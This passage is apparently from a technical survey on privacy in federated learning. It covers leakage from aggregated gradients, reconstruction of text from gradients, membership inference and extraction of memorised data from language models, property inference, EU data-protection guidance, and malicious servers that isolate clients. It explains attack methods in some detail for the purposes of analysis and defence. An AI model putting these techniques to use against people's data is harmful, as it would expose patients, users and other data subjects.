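Here $C$ is a constant, and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, which can be far smaller than the number of weights. Going from 10 clients to 100 reduces the bound to about a tenth. The proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution and that the gradients meet conditions that many common neural networks violate. Ngo and colleagues also object that nobody can compute the bound in practice.

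Elkordy and colleagues estimated experimentally that, with batches of 32 small colour photographs and more than 20 clients, the sum revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch. They put the information in each photograph at 1,403 bits, so a batch contains about 44,900 bits. Five percent of that is about 2,245 bits, which is more than the information in one photograph. A small percentage could therefore mean a little leakage about every image or a lot about one.

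The two papers are consistent. Choosing correctly between two candidates takes only one bit of information, a tiny fraction of 44,900. The bound also permits such an attack, since its second term alone allows about 15 bits with $d^* = 1{,}000$ and 50 clients. Both analyses imply that leakage grows with the dimension of the updates and falls with the number of clients.

Averages can also hide rare clients who are fully exposed. Elkordy and colleagues give an example with four clients in which the last quarter of the update is zero for all but one client, so that part of the sum is exactly that client's update. Something similar can happen in a language model that stores a separate list of numbers for each word. If only one of 1,000 clients typed a rare word, only that client's update changes the word's numbers through the word's use as input, and the other 999 updates don't hide the change.

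Elkordy and colleagues consider such cases unlikely when clients have similar data, but differential privacy has to cover them because it bounds the effect of any record, however unusual. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) prove that sums alone can meet this standard, for any usefully small δ, only if the gradient of every record a client might hold is a combination of the gradients of records already in the training data. Otherwise, a new record can push the sum in a direction that the other records could never produce, and an attacker who knows those other records can detect that record with certainty.

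Large models rarely meet this condition. If 100 clients have 500 records each, their 50,000 gradients can cover at most 50,000 directions, but the updates of a model with a million weights have a million directions. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the randomness in the updates is Gaussian and covers every direction, the sum is differentially private, and ε shrinks as more clients join. They add that in practice gradients may all lie in a small shared set of directions, which could be enough. Checking this would require inspecting individual clients' gradients, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

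### Recovering text from a combined gradient

The two-candidate test works only if the server already has the right candidate. Reconstruction attacks try to recover the training data without a candidate. Elkordy and colleagues ran such an attack on summed gradients from clients that each held 32 images of handwritten digits. The recovered images became less accurate as the number of clients grew, at almost the same rate as the mutual information fell.

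Recent attacks on language models cope better with mixed data. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, assume an honest-but-curious server that sees the average gradient of a batch of texts. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and the gradient of its first layer is built from the lists for the tokens in the batch. The attack uses this in three steps:

1. It checks which tokens in the vocabulary fit the gradient and keeps the best matches. It does so separately for the model's attention heads, the parallel units that relate tokens to one another, because each head's part of the gradient gives its own evidence.
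2. It assembles these tokens into candidate sentences, preferring those that fit the gradient and read fluently.
3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced, then picks a small set of candidates whose gradients together best match the observed one.

Li and Li tested the attack on GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. They scored the recovered text by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the right order, with 100 for a perfect match. The table compares their attack with DAGER, an attack from 2024, on batches of film reviews:

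| Reviews in the batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

On shorter sentences, SOMP still scored about 90 or more with batches of 16. It recovered some meaningful text even from batches of 128 reviews.

These experiments mix the texts of one client, whereas secure aggregation mixes the updates of many. The two cases are mathematically the same if every client sends a single gradient computed on the same number of texts. For example, the average gradient over 16 clients with 8 texts each equals the gradient of one batch of 128 texts. Secure aggregation would then hide which client a recovered text came from, unless the text itself identified the client, but it would not hide the text.

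In federated averaging, clients take several training steps before sending an update, so this equivalence no longer holds. Li and Li found that their attack still recovers substantial information from one client's update after several local steps, but they did not test sums of such updates. A round with thousands of phones would also produce a far larger mixture than any they tried. The result is therefore most worrying when a few organisations exchange gradients after every batch.

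*TIGER* (2026), another attack on language-model gradients, also assumes an honest-but-curious server. A server that alters the model can extract much more, but clients who inspect the model may notice. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that such a server can still extract useful information when it sees only aggregated gradients.

### Combining exact sums

A server that sees many sums can also sometimes combine them to work out individual values. Anyone who knows A + B, B + C and A + C can solve for all three values, as in the earlier example with the sums 7, 13 and 8. Dekker and colleagues investigated how often this happens by chance in decentralised learning, where each participant learns the sum of its direct neighbours' values.

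In randomly generated networks, a coalition of three participants with 15 neighbours between them could work out at least one neighbour's value exactly from its sums in 11.0% of cases. The coalition didn't choose its position or use any outside knowledge, and the size of the rest of the network didn't affect the rate.

The 11.0% figure applies when the neighbours' values never change. In a second experiment, participants became active in random order, and honest ones changed their values each time they became active. The three colluders then needed an average of 8.8 summations each to recover a value. This average covers only networks in which recovery was possible with unchanging values, so it can't be combined with the 11.0% figure to give a chance of success after 8.8 summations. Where recovery is possible, colluders have plenty of time to attempt it, because decentralised training often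 runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Whether exact recovery is possible depends on cycles in the network, which are paths that return to their starting point without repeating a connection. Dekker and colleagues prove that a coalition of $k$ participants cannot recover a value exactly if the network's shortest cycle is longer than $2k$. To isolate one value, the coalition has to cancel all the others, and it can cancel a value only if it appears in at least two of the coalition's sums. A path that goes from a sum to a value it contains, then to another sum containing that value, and so on, must therefore eventually return to an earlier point. This creates a cycle that alternates between colluders and neighbours, so it has at most $2k$ steps.

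In the example with A, B and C, each of three colluders is connected to two of the three neighbours. These connections form a cycle of length six, which equals $2k$, so the theorem does not apply. In a network without cycles, no coalition of any size can recover a value. The theorem requires each colluder to have either no honest neighbours or at least two, since a sum over one neighbour is that neighbour's value. It also rules out only exact recovery, so a coalition might still learn that two values are equal, or that one is four times the other. The guarantee no longer applies if the coalition already knows some values from elsewhere.

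A server in ordinary federated learning is in a stronger position than these colluders. Dekker and colleagues show that one participant who adds up $k$ different groups learns as much as $k$ colluders with one group each. A server that selects a new set of 60 from 100 clients each round quickly collects many different groups, and any two of them share at least 20 clients. Two groups that share at least two clients form a cycle of length four, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover this server's clients.

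### When updates change between rounds

These equations are exact only if the same value appears in more than one sum. This happens when salaries stay the same between two surveys, or when a participant in decentralised learning has not retrained between two of its neighbours' summations. In federated averaging, clients compute new updates in every round, so the server sees $A_1 + B_1$, $B_2 + C_2$ and $A_3 + C_3$, which are three equations with six unknowns.

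The equations are still useful if each client's updates are similar from round to round. The server can treat each update as the client's fixed average plus a fluctuation. Suppose the averages for A, B and C are 6, 1 and 7, but with fluctuations the sums for A + B, A + C and B + C are 7.3, 12.8 and 8.2. Solving the equations as if they were exact gives 5.95, 1.35 and 6.85. With more rounds than clients, the server can use linear regression to find the averages that best fit all the sums, and the fluctuations increasingly cancel out as rounds are added.

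An earlier attack estimated each client's whole average update in this way, then looked for signs of a particular record in it. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) presents a more reliable method. In each round, the server uses some data similar to the clients' to compute example updates with and without the record, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier first reduces an update to a single score, which is a weighted sum of its entries. Because this step is linear, the score of the sum of the clients' updates equals the sum of their individual scores.

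The server can therefore compute the total score for each round directly from the opened sum. It also knows who took part, so it can estimate each client's score by regression. The regression has one unknown per client instead of one for every weight in the model, and errors no longer build up across thousands of entries. The server then looks for the assignment of the record to clients that best explains the scores from all rounds. It counts rounds more heavily when its classifier works well in them, usually early in training, when a single record has more influence.

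Kerkouche and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers with 50 clients, five of which had the target image. The server selected ten clients at random in each of 300 rounds. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged clients that have the image) and recall (the share of clients with the image that are flagged). Flagging all 50 clients would score 0.18, while flagging four of the five and one other client would score 0.8. The attack peaked at 0.79 and 0.86 in two of their membership experiments, and the lowest score they report for any task is 0.69.

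The attack became less accurate with more clients, and also with more training images per client, because each image then affects the update less. It needed about twice as many rounds as clients to reach its best results, and Kerkouche and colleagues point out that any method of this kind needs at least as many rounds as clients. A keyboard app with millions of users and at most 10,000 rounds has far too few. A few hospitals that all take part in every round produce sums over the same group each time, so the server has no sums over different groups to compare. The attack is most dangerous for federations of tens or hundreds of clients whose participants change from round to round.

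Elkordy and colleagues' bound also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which favours methods that need fewer rounds. In their experiment on handwritten digits, federated averaging reached 85% accuracy after revealing 0.058% of the information in a client's dataset. When clients sent only a single gradient per round, each round revealed less, but training took so many more rounds that the total rose to 0.11%.

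### Restricting which clients are added together

These attacks compare sums over different groups, so a system can defend against them by restricting which groups it sums. A minimum group size is not enough, because if 999 values stay the same, a server could still subtract their sum from the sum of all 1,000 and learn the remaining value.

A central server can instead keep a record of past groups and refuse any new sum that would determine a single value. Researchers have studied this approach for statistical databases since the 1970s, and some proposed listing the permitted sums in advance. The check uses only the lists of participants, so a refusal reveals nothing about the data. However, the check prevents only exact recovery, and regression can still produce good estimates from the sums that pass.

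Decentralised networks have no central record-keeper, so Dekker and colleagues propose removing short cycles. A participant can find them by sending a unique message that its neighbours pass on for a limited number of steps. If the message comes back, the participant cuts the connection on which it arrived. In simulations with 50 participants, removing all cycles shorter than 25 steps prevented exact recovery by up to 12 colluders. But this left fewer routes for information, so the participants needed considerably more rounds to agree on an average. Dekker and colleagues conclude that the method is practical only where communication uses few resources.

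Fixed groups would stop regression as well. If A and B always take part together, every sum contains both of their updates or neither, and no calculation on the sums alone can separate them. After many rounds, the server can estimate the average of their combined update but not of A's alone. However, A is then effectively hidden by one other client instead of by everyone in the round, so the groups need to be large.

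Dropouts make fixed groups difficult to maintain. If B loses its connection in one round while A stays, the sum includes A without B, and the server can start to separate A's contribution from B's. To prevent this, the server has to leave A out too, which wastes A's work and slows training when connections are unreliable. Even perfectly maintained groups don't protect against attacks that need only one sum, such as the test of Ngo and colleagues or the reconstruction of text.

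## What the finished model reveals about the people in its data

If a training protocol keeps every sum, score and gradient secret-shared and opens only the final weights, $w_T$, the attacks on opened sums are impossible. But the protocol's security proof does not limit what the weights reveal about the training data, because the definition of security allows the parties to learn the weights.

### Why the proof permits any leak through the model

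A simulator has to reproduce a coalition's view from the coalition's inputs and outputs, and the model $w_T$ is one of those outputs. Let $h$ be any attack on the model, such as an algorithm that guesses from $w_T$ whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. If a trusted party did all the computation instead, the coalition would still receive $w_T$ and could run $h$ with the same success. The security definition only compares the real protocol with this ideal process, so it does not rule out leaks that occur in both.

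In an extreme case, a model contains all of its training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new example by finding the most similar training record and copying its label, so it has to store every record. Even a perfectly secure protocol for training one would give the whole dataset to whoever receives the model.

The parties can keep the weights secret-shared after training and answer queries under MPC, so that users receive predictions instead of weights. MPC's security guarantee still does not cover what users can infer from those predictions.

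Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) write in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* that designers usually assume the data owners have agreed on the function and accept what its output reveals, but that designers have few tools for judging which functions are acceptable.

### How many bits an average gives away

Baccarini and colleagues measured how much information leaks from one of the simplest possible outputs, an average salary. Between 2015 and 2017, surveys of the gender pay gap in the Boston area used MPC to compute such averages. The surveys' designers recommended at least five contributors but did not calculate how much protection that gave.

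The analysis divides the participants into attackers, targets and spectators, who are neither. Attackers can always subtract their own salaries from the total, so they learn the same amount whatever they enter, and only the spectators hide the targets. The paper measures the leak as a loss of entropy, which is the attackers' uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all salaries are independent draws from the same normal distribution, then with $t$ targets and $n$ spectators the attackers learn

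$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{t+n}{n} \text{ bits}.$$

For a single target, this gives:

| Spectators | Bits disclosed | Remaining spread of the attackers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | everything | 0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 91% |
| 24 | 0.03 | 98% |

The last column compares the standard deviation of the attackers' estimate after the survey with its value before. The earlier example of five clients, four of whom collude, belongs in the first row. Baccarini and colleagues found almost the same losses for three other distributions once there were at least four spectators. One was the log-normal, which economists often use to model salaries.

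They recommend five spectators to keep the loss below 5% of the initial entropy, and 24 to keep it below 1%. These percentages are less meaningful than the loss in bits, because the initial entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of measurement. In their salary model, the initial entropy was about 3 bits. Measuring the same salaries in a unit a thousand times smaller would add about 10 bits, so the loss with five spectators would drop from 4.3% to 1% even though the attackers had learned just as much.

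The figures are also averages over typical salaries, since the log-normal model describes about 99% of earners and leaves out the very rich. If six colleagues earn €200,000 on average and five of them earn about €50,000, the sixth earns about €950,000, and the others can probably guess who that is.

Repeating the survey reveals more, even if nobody's salary has changed. If a target takes part twice with ten spectators each time, and five of the spectators are the same people, the second survey discloses 31% as much as the first. A target who skips the second survey loses just as much, because the others' new total helps the attackers separate the target's salary from the old total. If all ten spectators return and the target stays away, subtracting one total from the other gives the target's salary exactly. Baccarini and colleagues therefore advise designers to replace about half the participants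 between surveys. To allow for an overlap of 40–60%, they raise the number of spectators from 5 to 7 for the 5% limit, and from 24 to 33 for the 1% limit.

Releasing a trained model reveals many numbers at once, and these weights depend on the data in a far more complicated way than an average does. Researchers therefore usually attack the model to measure how much it leaks about the data.

### Facts about smokers and facts about one smoker

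Any useful model reveals something about people, including people who are not in its training data. If hospitals jointly train a model that predicts cancer, it will show that smokers get cancer more often. An insurer could then raise the premium of a woman who smokes. She may have good reason to object, but leaving her record out of the training data would not have prevented the increase, because the other patients' records show the same pattern.

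But if the hospitals train the model only on cancer patients' records, and the insurer can tell that hers was among them, the insurer learns that she has cancer. It learns this because the hospitals used her record.

To tell how much an inference about a person depends on her record, one can train the model with and without that record and compare what an observer could infer about her from each version. Differential privacy uses the same comparison and limits only the part of an inference that depends on her record. If it also hid general patterns, such as the link between smoking and cancer, the model would be useless.

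The distinction is harder to apply to small groups. If only two patients in the data have a rare disease, whatever the model has learned about the disease comes from them. Removing either record might change its predictions considerably.

### Membership inference as a likelihood-ratio test

In membership inference, the attacker usually looks at the model's loss on the record in question. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct answer. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was in the training data.

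It is hard to decide which losses are unusual. A language model has a low loss on a common phrase even if the phrase came from other documents, and may have a high loss on a random string of digits that it saw in training. A single threshold for all records would therefore confuse non-members that are easy to predict with members that are hard to predict. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that most attacks without a separate threshold for each record have this weakness.

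The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced, solves the problem by learning what is normal for each record:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the training data and trains many models of the same kind as the target model, half of them with the record and half without. These are called reference models.
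2. It computes each reference model's loss on the record. This gives two distributions, $f_{\text{in}}$ for the models trained with the record and $f_{\text{out}}$ for the others. The original attack treats both as normal distributions.
3. It computes the target model's loss on the record, $\ell$, and the likelihood ratio $f_{\text{in}}(\ell)/f_{\text{out}}(\ell)$.
4. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, it concludes that the record was in the training data.

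The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that among all tests that use the loss and have the same false positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged), the likelihood-ratio test has the highest true positive rate (the share of members correctly flagged). This assumes that the attacker knows the two distributions, but in practice it has to estimate them. If the distributions are far from normal, the attack will be weaker than this optimum.

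Suppose models trained with a patient's record have an average loss of 1.0 on it, models trained without it have an average loss of 2.0, and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups. The target model's loss is 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\exp\left(\frac{(0.8-2.0)^2 - (0.8-1.0)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2}\right) = e^{2.8} \approx 16.$$

A loss of 0.8 is therefore about 16 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. An attacker who initially put the probability of membership at 50% should raise it to 94%, while one who started at 1% should raise it to only 14%.

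The choice of threshold matters just as much when the attacker tests many people. The next table assumes 100,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 are members, and gives every candidate the same two distributions as the patient:

| Flag if the loss is below | False positive rate | True positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 841 | 15,707 | 5% |
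| 0.84 | 1% | 37.2% | 372 | 990 | 27% |
| 0.45 | 0.1% | 13.8% | 138 | 99 | 58% |

On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the first threshold is the most accurate, at 84%, while the last is only 57% accurate. But among the 100,000 candidates, almost everyone the first threshold flags is a non-member, while most of the people the last one flags are members.

In 2021, when most papers still reported an attack's average accuracy, Carlini and colleagues argued that this measure can hide serious privacy leaks. An attack that recognises one in 100 members of the training data with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else is right just over 50% of the time on a balanced test. It looks harmless by that measure, yet it completely exposes the people it recognises. They proposed reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, and showed that most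 earlier attacks did badly by that measure. Their own attack was ten times as powerful at these low false positive rates.

Differential privacy implies that an attack's true positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate, plus δ. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% could find at most 0.27% of the members, compared with 13.8% in the table.

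### Why recent studies disagree about the risk

The most thorough test of membership inference on language models so far found a weak effect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, all modelled on GPT-2 from 2019. For each experiment, they took a fixed collection of up to 100 million web texts and trained every model on a different random half, so that each text was in the training data of some models and not others. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models.

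They scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the patient example above would give 0.92. When the models were trained on each text once, which is common in large training runs, the AUC across model sizes ranged from 0.547, for a model with 489 million weights, to 0.699, for one with 85 million. The AUC was 0.553 for the largest model, so larger models were not consistently more vulnerable to the attack.

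If we assume again that all records behave alike and that losses follow normal distributions, an AUC of 0.7 means the average losses for members and non-members are only about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack then finds about 0.9% of members. In reality, some texts are more exposed than others, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts used late in training tended to be at greater risk.

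Repeating the training data raised the AUC. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data, which kept the total amount of text processed the same.

Earlier studies of membership inference on large language models had reported results ranging from chance to an AUC of about 0.8, and Hayes and colleagues explain both extremes. The studies that did no better than chance mostly avoided reference models, because training a large language model is expensive. Many of the successful ones used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. An attack can tell these apart by topic and vocabulary without detecting membership. When researchers removed this difference, the same attacks often performed barely better than chance.

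For smaller models, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It found that earlier work had overstated LiRA's effectiveness against models whose developers had taken ordinary precautions against overfitting or had started from a model already trained on other data. With realistic thresholds and few members among the candidates, the share of flagged records that were actually members fell far below the nearly 100% found earlier. The worked example shows the same effect, since even a good test flags mostly non-members when members are rare. The attack's scores still ranked records meaningfully overall, but the extreme end of the ranking was unstable. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk and advises against relying on a single run to identify a few exposed records.

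Attacks also continue to improve. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), published six months later, reports a method that raised the true positive rate by more than 25% over strong earlier attacks at low false positive rates. A failed attack shows only that one method failed, so an auditor who relies on attacks alone will tend to underestimate how much the model leaks.

Which of these results applies to a federated model may depend on how it is trained. A language model that thousands of phones train together, each contributing a little text, resembles the setting Hayes and colleagues studied. Five hospitals with a few thousand patients each may train for hundreds of rounds on the same records, which gives the model many chances to memorise them. The weak results for language models therefore offer little reassurance in the hospitals' case, although the hospitals can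 reduce the risk by limiting overfitting or starting from a public model.

### Memorised text and images

Membership inference requires the attacker to have a candidate record, whereas an extraction attack recovers records from the model itself. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including people's names and phone numbers. By 2023, researchers had also recovered photographs of real people from image generators.

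In a typical attack on a language model, the attacker generates many texts and keeps those to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability. Repetitive texts also get high probabilities, so the attacker can compare each text's probability with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks it. A phone number with a very high probability is a better sign of memorisation than the same word repeated fifty times, because the phone number is much harder to compress.

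Hayes and colleagues found no correlation in their models between resistance to membership inference and resistance to extraction. This may be because a membership test can detect a small drop in loss, while extraction is realistic only when the loss is close to zero. If a model's average loss is 2 per token on a 50-token passage, the probability of generating the whole passage is $e^{-100}$. If training on the passage lowers the loss to 1.8 per token, a membership test may detect the change easily, but the probability of generating the passage is still only $e^{-90}$. At a loss of 0.05 per token, the model produces the passage about once in every twelve attempts.

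The reverse can happen with repeated text. If 10,000 documents contain the same paragraph, a model may reproduce it exactly, even though removing any one document has no noticeable effect on the loss. In a federated keyboard model, the repeated text might be a home address that one user has typed in hundreds of messages. A test that removes one message at a time would miss this leak, but one that removes all of the user's messages could find it, which is another reason to measure privacy per client on phones.

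### Properties of a client's data, and what participants already know

In property inference, an attacker tries to use a model to learn secrets about its whole training dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a certain disease or the share of a bank's loans in default. Early attacks worked on simple classifiers. Later ones worked on neural networks and on face generators, where the secret might be the racial composition of the training photographs.

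*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) extended the attack to language models that a company has fine-tuned, or trained further on its own data. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes two methods in this line of work. The attacker either estimates the property from texts that the model generates, or trains other models on data with known properties to learn how the property affects word frequencies. The first method requires no machine-learning expertise. If 450 of 1,000 generated medical dialogues describe female patients, the attacker estimates a share of 45%, with a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. The estimate is accurate only if the model reproduces the proportions in its data. The 2026 paper presents alignment, further training that shapes how a model responds, as a defence.

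A participant can learn more than an outsider from the same estimate. Suppose two hospitals each contributed 10,000 records, and the share of women among all the patients, estimated from the model, is 45%. An outsider learns only this combined share, but the first hospital knows that 60% of its own patients were women, so it can work out that the share at the second was about 30%. Record-level differential privacy does not prevent this, because the share depends on thousands of records.

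Participants have similar advantages in membership inference. They know how the federation trained the model and can use their own records as realistic data for reference models. They can also rule out their own records as the source of something the model has memorised. In a federation of two, it must then have come from the other party, unless they started from a model that had already memorised it.

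The strongest such attacker is a coalition that knows all the training data except one record. It can add a candidate for the missing record, repeat the training and compare the result with the real model. If training is deterministic, a wrong candidate will usually produce different weights. If training is randomized, the coalition can run the likelihood-ratio test with reference models that differ from the target only in that record and in their random choices. A participant that also manipulates its own contributions during training can learn even more.

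### When regulators treat a model as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. A federation therefore needs to know whether its finished model contains personal data, because if it does, everyone who uses the model has obligations under the GDPR.

The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and the EDPB answered that it is not always anonymous. Even if developers did not design a model to reveal training data, its weights may still contain personal information in mathematical form, so regulators have to judge each model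 separately. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

Both conditions concern the finished model, so a proof that the federation trained it securely satisfies neither. The opinion lists other evidence that regulators may consider, including measures against overfitting, differential privacy, the ratio of training data to weights, and the results of attacks such as membership inference. It warns that passing attack tests shows resistance only to the attacks that were tried. It also allows the level of testing to differ between a public model and one that only a company's employees can use.

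The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the use of a model if its developer can show that the model is anonymous and that using it involves no personal data. In its view, this use should then not be unlawful even if the developer broke the law while training the model.

Critics found the opinion too vague to apply. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and expected national regulators to reach different conclusions. Regulators had already disagreed before the opinion. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not store personal data.

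The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are more specific. The EDPB adopted them in July and accepted comments until 30 October, but they are still a draft. They distinguish between populations and individuals much as the smoking example does. If a bank uses an anonymised dataset of old loans to predict that a new applicant will default, the prediction is personal data, but this does not make the dataset personal data, because the applicant was never in it. For people who were in the data, the guidelines suggest making a second version of the dataset without their records and checking whether the inference still works. If it works equally well, it came from the population at large.

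Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, although the guidelines set no numerical threshold for how similar the two versions must be. Two training runs of a neural network on identical data can give different results, so a developer would need to train many models with the person's records and many without them, as in the likelihood-ratio test.

The guidelines also treat membership itself as potentially revealing. If someone can tell that a man's record is in supposedly anonymous data about a rowing club, they know he is a member. An attack can count even if it succeeds against only one person, but the attacker must be able to tell when it has succeeded. In one example, an attack correctly infers the salary of a single employee in a large organisation, but the guidelines do not consider it effective because the attacker can only guess which of its inferences is correct. By the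 same reasoning, an attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is more relevant to a regulator than its average accuracy.

Property inference is harder to place in this framework. The share of women among a hospital's patients may be a business secret, but it usually reveals nothing about any identifiable patient. A share of 0% or 100% is an exception because it reveals every patient's sex. In the guidelines' example, a manager who sees that every member of a team rated the company poorly learns each member's opinion.

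The same model can also be anonymous for one party and personal data for another. The guidelines reflect the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), published by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Under this approach, regulators ask what each party could realistically find out with the information and tools available to it. A hospital that knows most of the training data may be able to identify a patient from the model even if the public cannot.

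Hospitals in a federation might agree by contract not to attack the model. The EDPB accepts such bans only as a supplement to technical measures, because parties can change or ignore a contract. It also advises against relying on a party's apparent lack of motive to identify anyone.

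## When parties do not follow the protocol

Most of the proofs described so far assume honest-but-curious parties, which follow every instruction but may study what they receive. This assumption excludes a server that sends some clients a different model, a server that alters its secret shares, and a company that fills a training round with its own devices. It also makes protocols much more efficient. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) note in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* that much research on secure machine learning and several widely used software frameworks rely on this assumption.

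### The argument from reputation

The main argument for the assumption, as already mentioned, is that an organisation caught cheating would risk legal penalties and its reputation. Jagielski and colleagues also describe the argument that cheating would distort training so badly that the partners would notice, for example when they tested the model's accuracy. Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury (2026) similarly argue in *NOMAI* that a commercial server is unlikely to collude with users because it is accountable. Assuming no collusion would allow a shortcut in their protocol, although their experiments do not use it.

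Contracts and audits deter cheating only if someone can detect it. An altered secret share looks as random as a correct one, so the messages of a protocol that assumes honest-but-curious parties may contain no evidence of cheating.

Employees may also cheat without the organisation having decided to. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* that two or three employees can typically approve a change to a company's code, so a small group could misuse a server. The server could cheat in a few rounds and behave normally in the rest, which would still produce a useful model. The disagreement is therefore about whether a party can gain by cheating without its partners noticing.

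### Different models for different clients

Secure aggregation hides each client's update inside a sum, but clients compute their updates from a model that the server sends them. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can isolate one client's update by sending different clients different models.

In the earlier example of secure aggregation, clients A, B and C had updates of 7, 12 and 30, and the server learned only that they add up to 49. Suppose the server sends the real model to C, but sends A and B a model whose gradient is zero whatever their data. This is possible because a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input. If the weights keep every ReLU's input negative, small changes to the weights don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. The updates are then 0, 0 and 30, and the correct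 sum is C's update.

The number of clients makes no difference, because every client except C contributes only zeros to the sum. The attack also works in federated averaging, where the other clients return the false weights unchanged and the server subtracts them from the sum.

A and B could become suspicious when their gradients are zero, so Pasquini and colleagues also describe a less visible version. The server manipulates only a few weights, so that their gradient is non-zero for the target if its batch contains a particular record and always zero for everyone else. In tests on an image classifier, manipulating two weights was enough for the server to tell with about 99% accuracy whether a given image was in the target's batch, with batches of up to 128 images. Its only errors were false alarms caused by similar images.

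These attacks do not contradict the security proof for the aggregation protocol, because the protocol allows the server to learn the sum of whatever updates the clients submit. For the updates 0, 0 and 30, a trusted party would also have announced 30. Even the theorem for malicious servers holds, because it covers only the addition, and the server interfered before the addition began.

In the composition theorem's terms, the high-level protocol is the whole training round, in which the server sends out a model and the clients then call for a sum of their updates. To certify the round, a designer must prove that it privately computes the sum of updates all computed from the same model. This premise is false if the server can send different clients different models, however secure the sub-protocol for addition is.

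### Checking that everyone has the same model

Clients can prevent this attack by comparing the models they received. The server relays their messages and could replace them, so each client has to sign a short fingerprint of its model. This can add a round of communication.

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a method that needs no extra round, in which each pair of clients computes its mask from both the shared seed and the model. The mask then cancels only when their models match. In the example, A might add 24 while C subtracts 70, which would leave the server with a meaningless total.

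Both methods require public keys that clients can trust, since otherwise the server could impersonate the other clients. This requirement is hard to remove. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds several checks against a malicious server but still assumes that keys are initially registered honestly. *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) uses additional servers between the clients and the main server to compare the models, which works if at least one of these servers and two clients are honest.

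Sun and colleagues include a check for matching model weights in the function they certify. In their system, small committees of users compute gradients using secret-shared data and weights. The ideal functionality receives the weights for every committee and stops if they differ.

A consistency check does not stop the server from sending the same harmful model to everyone. The sum might then reveal that someone in the round has a particular record, though not who.

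### False clients

A server that decides who takes part can isolate a client without sending different models. Boenisch and colleagues describe a server that places one real client in a round with devices the server controls. Because the server has those devices' updates, it can subtract them from the sum. The aggregation theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that fewer clients than the threshold collude with the server. Google researchers added 189 such devices to the training of Gboard for a research project, showing that they can join a real system.

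The attack becomes weaker as more honest clients take part. Boenisch and colleagues tested rounds with 50 participants, each holding 20 images, in which the server also altered the model to make single images easier to extract. When the target was the only honest client, the server could separate 87% of its images from one another, according to the paper's table (the text gives 95%). The share fell to 40% with ten honest clients and to zero with 40 honest clients. The recovered images were noisy because each honest client added a little noise to its update, but too little to protect a client when the others added none.

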